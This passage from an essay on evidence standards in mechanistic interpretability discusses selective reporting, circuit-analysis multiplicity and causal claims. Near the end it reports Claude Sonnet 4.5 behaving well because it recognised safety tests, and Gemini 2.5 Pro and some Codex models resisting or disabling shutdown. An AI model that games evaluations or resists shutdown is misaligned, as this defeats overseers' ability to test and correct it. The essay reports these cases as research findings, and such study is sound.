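Finally, researchers choose what to measure and what to show. Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems, injected features for "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and report that the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. Yet one line they print among the successes ends in "a timid hare". That line is a success only if the model could express the idea of a rabbit without writing the word. A researcher who decides this after reading the lines can raise or lower the success rate.

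The 70 percent figure is still valuable because it comes from a random sample and includes the failures. But it doesn't measure how often the model plans by itself. If these poems resembled the earlier ones, about half had no detectable planned word, so the injection must have worked in some of those too.

### The defence of success cases

As precautions, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings in advance and tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing which cases to study. If researchers choose a case because its graph looks interesting, the intervention is still a fair test, and a success is as informative as it would be on any other prompt. Choosing cases first would not help if researchers dropped a case after its intervention failed.

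Both papers also describe prompts on which the method failed, such as the scrambled request for malware, and Ameisen and colleagues report the awkward answer 91 as well as the more satisfying 98. They also publish graphs for a random sample of ordinary text and tested every feature on 20 prompts, rather than only the features they found interesting.

The main defence is that the case studies are existence proofs. Lindsey and colleagues claim that particular mechanisms operate in certain contexts, but say they cannot guarantee that similar ones operate elsewhere. One convincing example is enough to support this kind of claim. If Claude uses Texas as an intermediate step on the Dallas prompt, then it can reason in two steps, however many other prompts produced an unreadable graph. Lindsey and colleagues also compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries people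 make with it.

This answers the complaint about prompts well, but it doesn't address the choice of layers and strengths. An existence proof has to be convincing on its own prompt, and it becomes less convincing if the intervention had many chances to succeed there.

Researchers have a technical reason to try several layers. In constrained patching, a range that is too short leaves out part of a feature's contribution, while one that is too long overwrites its downstream effects. For the word "Analytics" in the acronym example, most of the influence in the graph passed through features in layer 13 and later, so Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect to level off before layer 13 and then shrink. They plotted it for every possible end layer. The clamping causes the eventual decline, but where the decline begins depends on which layers carry the influence. Testing the prediction therefore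 requires more of the curve than its highest point.

### One success in ten tries

The effect of selective reporting on confidence is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a reader thinks a proposed circuit has a 30 percent chance of being correct. At any given setting (a layer range and an intervention strength), a correct circuit passes the test 80 percent of the time and an incorrect one passes 20 percent.

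If the researcher fixes one setting in advance and the circuit passes, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the reader's confidence should rise to

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

Now suppose that the researcher tries ten independent settings and counts any success. A wrong circuit fails all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so it passes at least once about 89 percent of the time. A right circuit is almost certain to pass at least once. The reader's confidence should therefore be

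0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.89) ≈ 0.32

which is barely higher than before the experiment.

| Independent settings tried | Chance that a wrong circuit passes at least once | Confidence after "it passed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.32 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.30 |

A reader who sees one successful intervention can't tell which row applies unless the researcher reports the number of attempts. Reporting how many succeeded is better still. If k of n independent settings pass, the likelihood ratio is

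4ᵏ × (1/4)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 4²ᵏ⁻ⁿ

With eight successes in ten, the ratio is 4,096 and confidence rises from 30 percent to above 99.9 percent. With five, the ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 30 percent. With one, the ratio is about 1 in 65,000 and the circuit is almost certainly wrong. A paper that showed only the best setting could look the same in all three cases.

Real settings are rarely independent. An intervention that works up to layer 16 will probably work up to layer 17. If all ten settings always gave the same result, trying ten would be the same as trying one, and confidence would rise to 0.63. If they behaved like three independent settings, it would rise to 0.47. Correlation therefore reduces how much confidence is lost by picking the best setting, but it also reduces how much is gained from a long run of successes. Getting the predicted answer at eight neighbouring layers is much weaker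 evidence than getting it in eight independent settings.

Selection also does less harm when the test is hard to pass by luck. Suppose a wrong circuit produces a particular new answer, such as "Sacramento", only 1 percent of the time. Over ten independent settings, it would do so at least once about 10 percent of the time, so a success would still raise confidence from 0.3 to 0.82, compared with 0.97 for one fixed setting. A search over layers is therefore less worrying for the California swap than for an experiment that only makes "Austin" less likely.

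These pass rates are assumptions, but researchers can estimate the rate for one kind of wrong circuit. They can test random sets of features at the same ten settings, because a control tested at only one would be too easy to beat. They can then keep the best result for each set and count how often it passes.

### Flexibility that readers cannot see

Psychologists have studied the same problem. *False-positive psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used simulations and two real experiments to show how easily researchers can find evidence for a false hypothesis if they are flexible about how they collect, analyse and report data. Psychologists usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive, but a researcher who runs ten independent analyses and reports whichever one works has a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive. The paper proposed six requirements for authors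 and four guidelines for reviewers so that authors would disclose these choices.

In 2009, neuroscience researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, using random weights in place of learned ones. It searches the model's activity on 300 sentences from film reviews for patterns that correlate with whether a review is positive. Some correlations pass the usual 5 percent threshold, but they would not pass after a correction for the number of comparisons.

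Such a correction isn't always enough. An effect can be much larger than chance but no larger than the same analysis would find in a random network, as with the feature labels that Heap and colleagues tested. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on a randomised model as well. For the Dallas circuit, a fully random model would be a poor comparison, since it couldn't name capitals. The paper also suggests randomising only one part of a model, or using a copy from partway through training, and either would probably be more informative here.

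The choice of measure alone can change the conclusion about a circuit. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the GPT-2 circuit for the name task, which had originally recovered 87 percent of the full model's margin. They disabled whole components or single connections outside the circuit by replacing activations with averages or with values from another prompt, either at every token or only at positions the circuit's definition allowed. Depending on the combination of methods, the score could fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent. The combination that best matched the original hypothesis had a median well above 100 percent, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

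Even the order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the full model has margins of 4 and 1 on two prompts, while the circuit has a margin of 2 on both. If researchers average the margins first, the circuit recovers 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80 percent. If they calculate a percentage for each prompt first, they get 50 and 200 percent, which average to 125. The score also rose substantially when Miller and colleagues switched to calculating percentages first for the real circuit. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's margin is close to zero.

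Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. This variety may be legitimate, because researchers can use different methods to answer different questions. In one tiny hand-built model, a connection carried only information about token positions, which was the same for every input. Zeroing the connection therefore destroyed the information, but resampling the connection with a value from another input preserved it. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. Researchers can reasonably answer either way, but readers need to know if the researchers chose their answer after seeing which one gave the better score.

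### Thousands of defensible analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices can change a conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work, and a circuit could be part of that documentation. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts studying the same model with the same software would make the same statement about it.

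Mahale used GPT-2 small, again on the task of choosing the right name, and varied seven choices, including how the software searches for a circuit, how it disables components, how it scores the result and how large a circuit it keeps. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mostly used and how many components it involved.

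Of 15,840 preregistered combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a statement. In the others, no circuit met the required score. Mahale compared the statements in pairs and found that 73.2 percent disagreed. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their combined connections. The most common statement (41 percent) placed the behaviour in early layers and many components, and the next most common (28 percent) placed it in late layers and few components. An analyst who wanted either conclusion could have found a defensible way to reach it.

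No single rule would fix this. The scoring metric had the most influence, but even among analyses that used the same metric, 59.4 percent of pairs disagreed.

Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. Size also distorted the comparison with random circuits:

| Pairs compared | Disagreement, discovered circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
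|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Circuits of equal size only | 27.5% | 42.3% |

Discovered circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size, so the searches had found something about the model, although the statements still often conflicted about which layers were responsible. Pooling all sizes makes random circuits look more consistent than discovered ones, but this is misleading because a large random circuit touches every component in the model and so always produces the same statement.

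The 73.2 percent is not the rate at which two real research groups would disagree, because Mahale gave every combination equal weight. About a third of the statements came from circuits with just ten connections, which few researchers would publish as an explanation of the task. Pass rates also differed so much between metrics that one of the four supplied 52 percent of the statements instead of the planned 25 percent. On the other hand, researchers who are looking for a striking result don't choose their settings at random, and the grid shows how much that choice can change the result.

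The study covers one small model and one task. Its circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLPs, not transcoder features, and none of its tests resembles the California swap. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often the Dallas result would change under different settings. When the paper appeared in August 2026, Mahale had registered a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it.

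### Different circuits, different behaviour?

These disagreements would matter less if the circuits all worked the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for copying words could look different and still be interchangeable. Mahale checked whether this explained the results for the name task by measuring whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right.

Mahale's two circuits agreed on 60 percent of examples, but two circuits can agree often just because both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when two circuits agree only as often as expected by chance, given their accuracies. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing which examples one circuit got right was almost no help in predicting which ones the other would get right.

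In the copying study, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples in all but the smallest model. This seems to contradict Mahale's result, but the circuits in that study were also much more accurate. Two circuits that are each right 90 percent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will agree on

0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent

of examples. The copying circuits had average accuracies of 88 to 96 percent, which would produce agreement of roughly 79 to 92 percent by chance. The raw agreement is therefore almost no evidence that they share a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it for a narrower purpose, to check whether circuits found with words of the same frequency agreed more than others, and they did not. Their case for a shared mechanism rests on the experiments in which they moved connections and internal states between conditions.

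Mahale's kappa doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, either. Two noisy versions of one mechanism could fail on different examples, especially after researchers disable the rest of the model. The circuits' average accuracy also ranged from 51 to 95 percent, depending on their size, and the weakest hardly performed the task.

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the search method and its threshold fixed within each model, while Mahale changed the method. Both results could hold, because circuits that one method finds on different examples may be interchangeable even if circuits found by different methods are not.

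### Repairing the evidence

The simplest fix is to report the results at every intervention strength tested. Lindsey and colleagues did part of this when they replaced features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" in English, French and Chinese prompts. They injected the synonym features at six times their normal activation. Reported alone, that strength might look as if they had picked it because it worked. But they report that the intervention began to work at about four times the normal activation in all three languages. A shared threshold is less likely to occur by chance than three successes at a strength chosen after seeing the results.

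Publishing failed interventions also helps, provided that a failure can count against the hypothesis. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a system that finds attention heads by matching descriptions of what they do. On the name task, the heads it found were no better than random ones at restoring the right answer. The paper reports this result and gives three reasons why it doesn't invalidate the system. One of these reasons has independent support. Even seven well-known name mover heads restored only 11.7 percent of the effect, so the test could hardly have separated good choices from random ones. But if a right hypothesis and a wrong one are equally likely to fail a test, they are also equally likely to pass it, so the same scepticism would have applied if the heads had beaten random ones.

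Held-out prompts let researchers search freely and then test what they found. Suppose they use one set of prompts to choose the best of ten settings, which raises confidence from 0.30 to 0.32. They then apply that setting unchanged to a new prompt. If the earlier pass rates still hold, a wrong circuit has a 20 percent chance of passing this test, and a success raises confidence to 0.66. Another independent success raises it to 0.88.

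Bayat Makou and colleagues followed this approach. They chose each model's search threshold on one mixed set of words and kept that threshold for every other condition, then scored each circuit on 225 examples that had not been used to find it. Each circuit also beat all 100 random circuits of the same size. Researchers could do the same for state capitals by choosing a layer range and strength on the California swap and keeping them for every other state. When a default strength failed, Birardi and Paulo searched for one that worked, so the success rate at the default strength alone would be more useful. Once researchers adjust the settings in response to a failure on the new prompts, those prompts are no longer held out.

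Preregistration records predictions before the results are known. For example, *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studies Mamba-2, a language model without standard attention. The study fixed its grid of interventions and main predictions in advance, and the paper labels controls added during revision as post hoc. The study then repeated 102 of its experiments on a second collection of texts. One apparent symmetry in how the model handled line breaks did not replicate, and the paper now describes it as specific to the first collection.

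A registered prediction can still use a poor measure. Mahale predicted that the statements about circuits would disagree more often than the circuits' answers, by at least 10 percentage points. The overall gap was 33 points, so the prediction succeeded. But when circuits of equal size were compared, the gap fell short of 10 points at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six the answers disagreed more often than the statements. Mahale reported both results, and had drafted two abstracts beforehand so that neither outcome could be presented as a surprise.

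Attribution graphs are mainly a tool for discovery, and researchers can't preregister a mechanism they haven't discovered yet. But they can write down their predictions after reading the graph and before the first intervention. For the California swap, they could record the layer range, the strength and the number of other settings they intend to try, along with the rule that the swap succeeds only if "Sacramento" is the top answer.

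## How strong a claim should an intervention result be used to make?

After running the California swap, a researcher could report that injecting certain features changed the answer, which is what happened. Reporting that the model computes the state before it outputs the capital would go far beyond that observation. Some researchers have proposed rules for matching such claims to the evidence, while others would rather judge interpretability research by what people can do with it.

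### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished three levels of causal question. For the Dallas prompt, they would be:

- Association: are the Texas features active when the model answers "Austin"?
- Intervention: if researchers suppress the Texas features, how does the probability of "Austin" change on average over a set of prompts?
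- Counterfactual: on this run, where the model answered "Austin", would it have answered something else if the Texas features had been off?

Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher level. For example, an average over many prompts may not show what happens on each one. If removing a component lowers the margin by 2 on half the prompts and raises it by 2 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though the margin changes on every prompt.

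Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state three things with every claim: the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they used, and the explanations that their evidence can't tell apart. The first is less obvious than it sounds. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that researchers use the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. They define a circuit's faithfulness as

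(circuit's margin − margin with everything disabled) ÷ (full model's margin − margin with everything disabled)

Someone looking for components that help the model perform a task wants this number to be high. Someone trying to explain everything the model does wants it to be 1, because components that hurt performance are part of the explanation too. A score of 1.3 is therefore better than a score of 1 for the first purpose and worse for the second. The benchmark scores circuits on the two goals separately.

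One of the cases that Joshi and colleagues analyse is called "Sufficient ≠ Necessary". Researchers patch a set of components, the model's behaviour changes, and the paper calls those components "the mechanism". The experiment has established only that

average output with the components changed ≠ average output without the change

Joshi and colleagues call this sufficiency, although it is really just an effect, since no particular answer has to appear. Calling the components "the mechanism" also implies that the model needed them and that no others would have done the job. Neither follows, because another pathway might produce the same behaviour. To show necessity, they would want evidence that

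output on this input with the components set to zero ≠ the model's actual output on this input

along with a statement of what stays fixed during the change. Uniqueness would also require ruling out the other pathways.

In one study, Claude Opus 4.5 compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them to estimate how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. In 53.5 percent of cases, a reader could take the wording as a higher-level claim than the method supports. This figure depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. Excluding claims that went too far only through conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowered it to 47 percent. When seven language models coded the same claims with identical instructions, their figures ranged from 34 to 66 percent.

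Even the paper's own rules conflict over the word "encodes". The coding instructions treat it as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist for researchers at the end of the paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. An author who followed the checklist could write a sentence that the study would count as two levels too strong. Joshi and colleagues do stress that they measured how readers might interpret the wording, not whether the findings were wrong.

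### Rerunning the network

Joshi and colleagues argue that most interpretability experiments cannot support counterfactual claims. Such claims are hard to support in medicine because, when a patient takes a drug and recovers, nobody can see what would have happened to that patient without it. But researchers can rerun a language model on the same prompt with one activation changed and look at the answer.

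Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps: infer the hidden background conditions from what happened, make the change, and work out the consequences with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues apply it to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have answered if layer 5 had been in the state it reaches on "The Colosseum is in". In their view, activation patching performs only the second step, because it lacks a structural model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others.

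But a neural network's code and weights are such a set of equations. Researchers also know the prompt, the weights and, if the model picks its words at random, the random seed, so they have no hidden conditions to infer. They can then get the consequences by running the rest of the network. Joshi and colleagues don't seem to have settled the matter. Their coding instructions count patching on one specific prompt as counterfactual evidence, but they list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

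The objection is right about the narrow question of whether features are necessary on a particular prompt when they are replaced with zero. If researchers set the Texas features to zero on the Dallas prompt, those features were necessary in that test if the model no longer answers "Austin", and unnecessary if it still does.

Rerunning the experiment is not enough to support a broader claim, because the result can depend on the replacement value. Mueller and colleagues note that this choice largely defines the task. In the name task, swapping one of the names for a random one tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, not whether it can produce the right name. The result can also depend on whether attention patterns stay frozen and whether backup components can respond.

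The claim that the model would have answered differently if it had not represented Texas is even harder to support. The weights determine how activations depend on one another, but we can't read from them which activations represent Texas. Researchers would need to know that the label is right and that the features capture all of the model's information about Texas, with none left in the error nodes. For claims about concepts, then, Joshi and colleagues are right that rerunning the network is not enough.

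A rerun also covers only one input. Researchers can repeat it on many prompts, but if they publish only the average, they lose the information about individual cases. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define a necessity score as

1 − (average performance without the component ÷ average performance of the intact model)

If performance is measured by the margin, a score of 0.5 could mean that every prompt lost half its margin, which would leave every correct answer in place. It could also mean that half the prompts lost their entire margin and the rest lost none. Publishing the result for each prompt would show which happened.

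### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu (2026) sum up a related complaint as "Validation is not identification" in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. A validation result describes what changed when researchers intervened. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for that change to support a claim about a particular mechanism. For example, a patch that changes the answer reveals the model's normal route only if it did not activate a dormant one, and we can't determine whether it did from the size of the change.

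They borrow their remedy from economics. An economist who claims that extra schooling raises earnings has to explain why people with more schooling are otherwise comparable to people with less, so that critics know which assumption to attack. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers who make causal claims to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
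2. Name the strategy that is supposed to justify a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion shifts if it is violated, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

To show that this is needed, they first audited ten papers, which they chose deliberately and one person coded. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately, and three did so in part. The two papers that kept validation and identification separate were both critiques of existing methods.

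In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers. This audit also found no section dedicated to assumptions, and the coders judged that 19 to 26 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year. A section on assumptions would normally appear in the body of a paper, so they would probably have found none even if all 30 papers had one. The likelihood ratio for finding none is therefore close to 1, although Lin and Liu present this as their robust finding.

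Agreement between the coders was also modest. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.56 for the type of claim in the abstract to 0.26 for whether the authors disclosed assumptions. Lin and Liu take the low figure as a sign that authors don't state their assumptions clearly, but it could also mean that the coding rules were unclear.

The first audit has a different problem, because a paper can test an assumption without calling it one. Lin and Liu list circuit completeness as an assumption behind activation patching, and they classify Wang and colleagues' original paper on the name task as having no test that could falsify its assumptions. But Wang and colleagues did test whether their circuit was complete, and they reported cases where it was not.

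The audits are therefore weak evidence about how common the problem is, but the proposed rule doesn't depend on them. For the California swap, a list of assumptions might include that the injection works through a route the model normally uses, and that the injected features represent the state rather than the region. A reader who doubted the first assumption would know that the swap might show only a way to steer the model. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such lists could become boilerplate. They also exempt papers that avoid causal language, but that exemption should rarely apply to intervention studies, since "changing this feature changed the answer" is a causal claim.

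### When is a reliable handle enough?

Some researchers doubt that a full explanation is the right goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are problems in today's models that stand in for problems researchers expect in future ones.

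The DeepMind team's main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers found a misalignment rate of 0 percent, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and only partly understood what the model was doing. The DeepMind team concludes that useful work doesn't require deep understanding.

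Understanding the direction still matters because, according to a footnote in the same post, it might also contain concepts related to misalignment. Subtracting it could then have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's researchers don't think this happened, but they say it is important to check. One way would be to subtract the direction when the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If misbehaviour rose there too, the subtraction would be doing more than making the model less suspicious.

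The pragmatic approach can also test explanations, because a proxy task can be a prediction derived from a hypothesis about the model. The team also warns against trusting a proxy too much, since a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead consider qualitative investigations the best way to judge a method's value. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that any particular discovery is correct. Attribution graphs could be well worth using even if many of the mechanisms they suggest turned out to be wrong. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Jack Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research.

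Joshi and colleagues reply to the pragmatists that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would hold on the proxy but fail on the real problem. They cite classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, which performed poorly on data unlike their training data. The DeepMind team had expected these classifiers to generalise better than others, but proxy tasks showed that they mostly did not. Joshi and colleagues argue that their framework would make such failures predictable, but concede that nobody has yet tested it on failures that weren't already known.

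Whether a reliable handle is enough depends on where people will use it. Suppose an intervention prevents some behaviour on 300 out of 300 randomly chosen prompts. If it failed 1 percent of the time, a run like that would have a probability of only

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the failure rate is probably below 1 percent for prompts from the same source, whatever the mechanism. The calculation doesn't apply to prompts from another source, such as people trying to get around the intervention. To expect success there, researchers need a reason to think that the same mechanism will be at work, and an explanation can provide one.

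In another of Google DeepMind's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished working through maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This was good evidence about Gemini in that setting. But when the research group Palisade tried the same fix on some Codex models, those models occasionally still resisted shutdown. The DeepMind team can only speculate about why, because it has no access to their internals.

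### One finding in four sentences

A paper could report the California swap in any of the following four ways, each making a stronger claim than the last.

An intervention result can support a claim such as "On the Dallas prompt, suppressing the Texas features and injecting the California features made 'Sacramento' the model's top answer." The evidence is the run, reported with the layers, the strengths and the number of settings tried. Anyone with access to the model and its transcoder can check the claim by rerunning the experiment.

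"Swapping the features of one US state for those of another usually makes the model name the second state's capital." To justify the word "usually", researchers need a success rate over many states and phrasings, at settings they chose beforehand, and a comparison with random features. Barez and colleagues suggest also checking that the intervention affects the target behaviour more than others, and measuring how consistent its effect is when the prompt is reworded:

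consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect ÷ average squared effect)

Effects of 1 and 3 on two phrasings give a score of 0.8, while effects of 2 and −2 give 0. The published swaps on Claude 3.5 Haiku cover too few states and phrasings for this. Birardi and Paulo's success rate across all pairs of states on Gemma-2-2B comes closer to supporting the sentence, although their generous scoring rule makes it weaker evidence.

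The claim that the model reached "Austin" by way of Texas, and would otherwise have given a different answer, has two parts that require different evidence. Anthropic makes roughly the first part of the claim in its summary for general readers. That part requires evidence that the features represent Texas, for instance from questions about a state's largest city, and that the model normally uses this route. The second part requires rerunning the Dallas prompt with a natural value in place of the Texas features and the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" left open. If the shortcut alone can produce the answer, the first part could be true even though the second is false.

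The claim "Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of a city's state by identifying the state and then recalling its capital" covers prompts that nobody has tested and implies that the model uses no other route. To support it, researchers would have to show that the model still performs well when they scramble everything the account treats as irrelevant, that rival circuits fail tests this one passes, and that the account's predictions hold for new cities and unfamiliar phrasings. The evidence is unlikely to meet all these conditions. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour. With results like those, an author could still write that the model "mostly" works this way and give the percentage.
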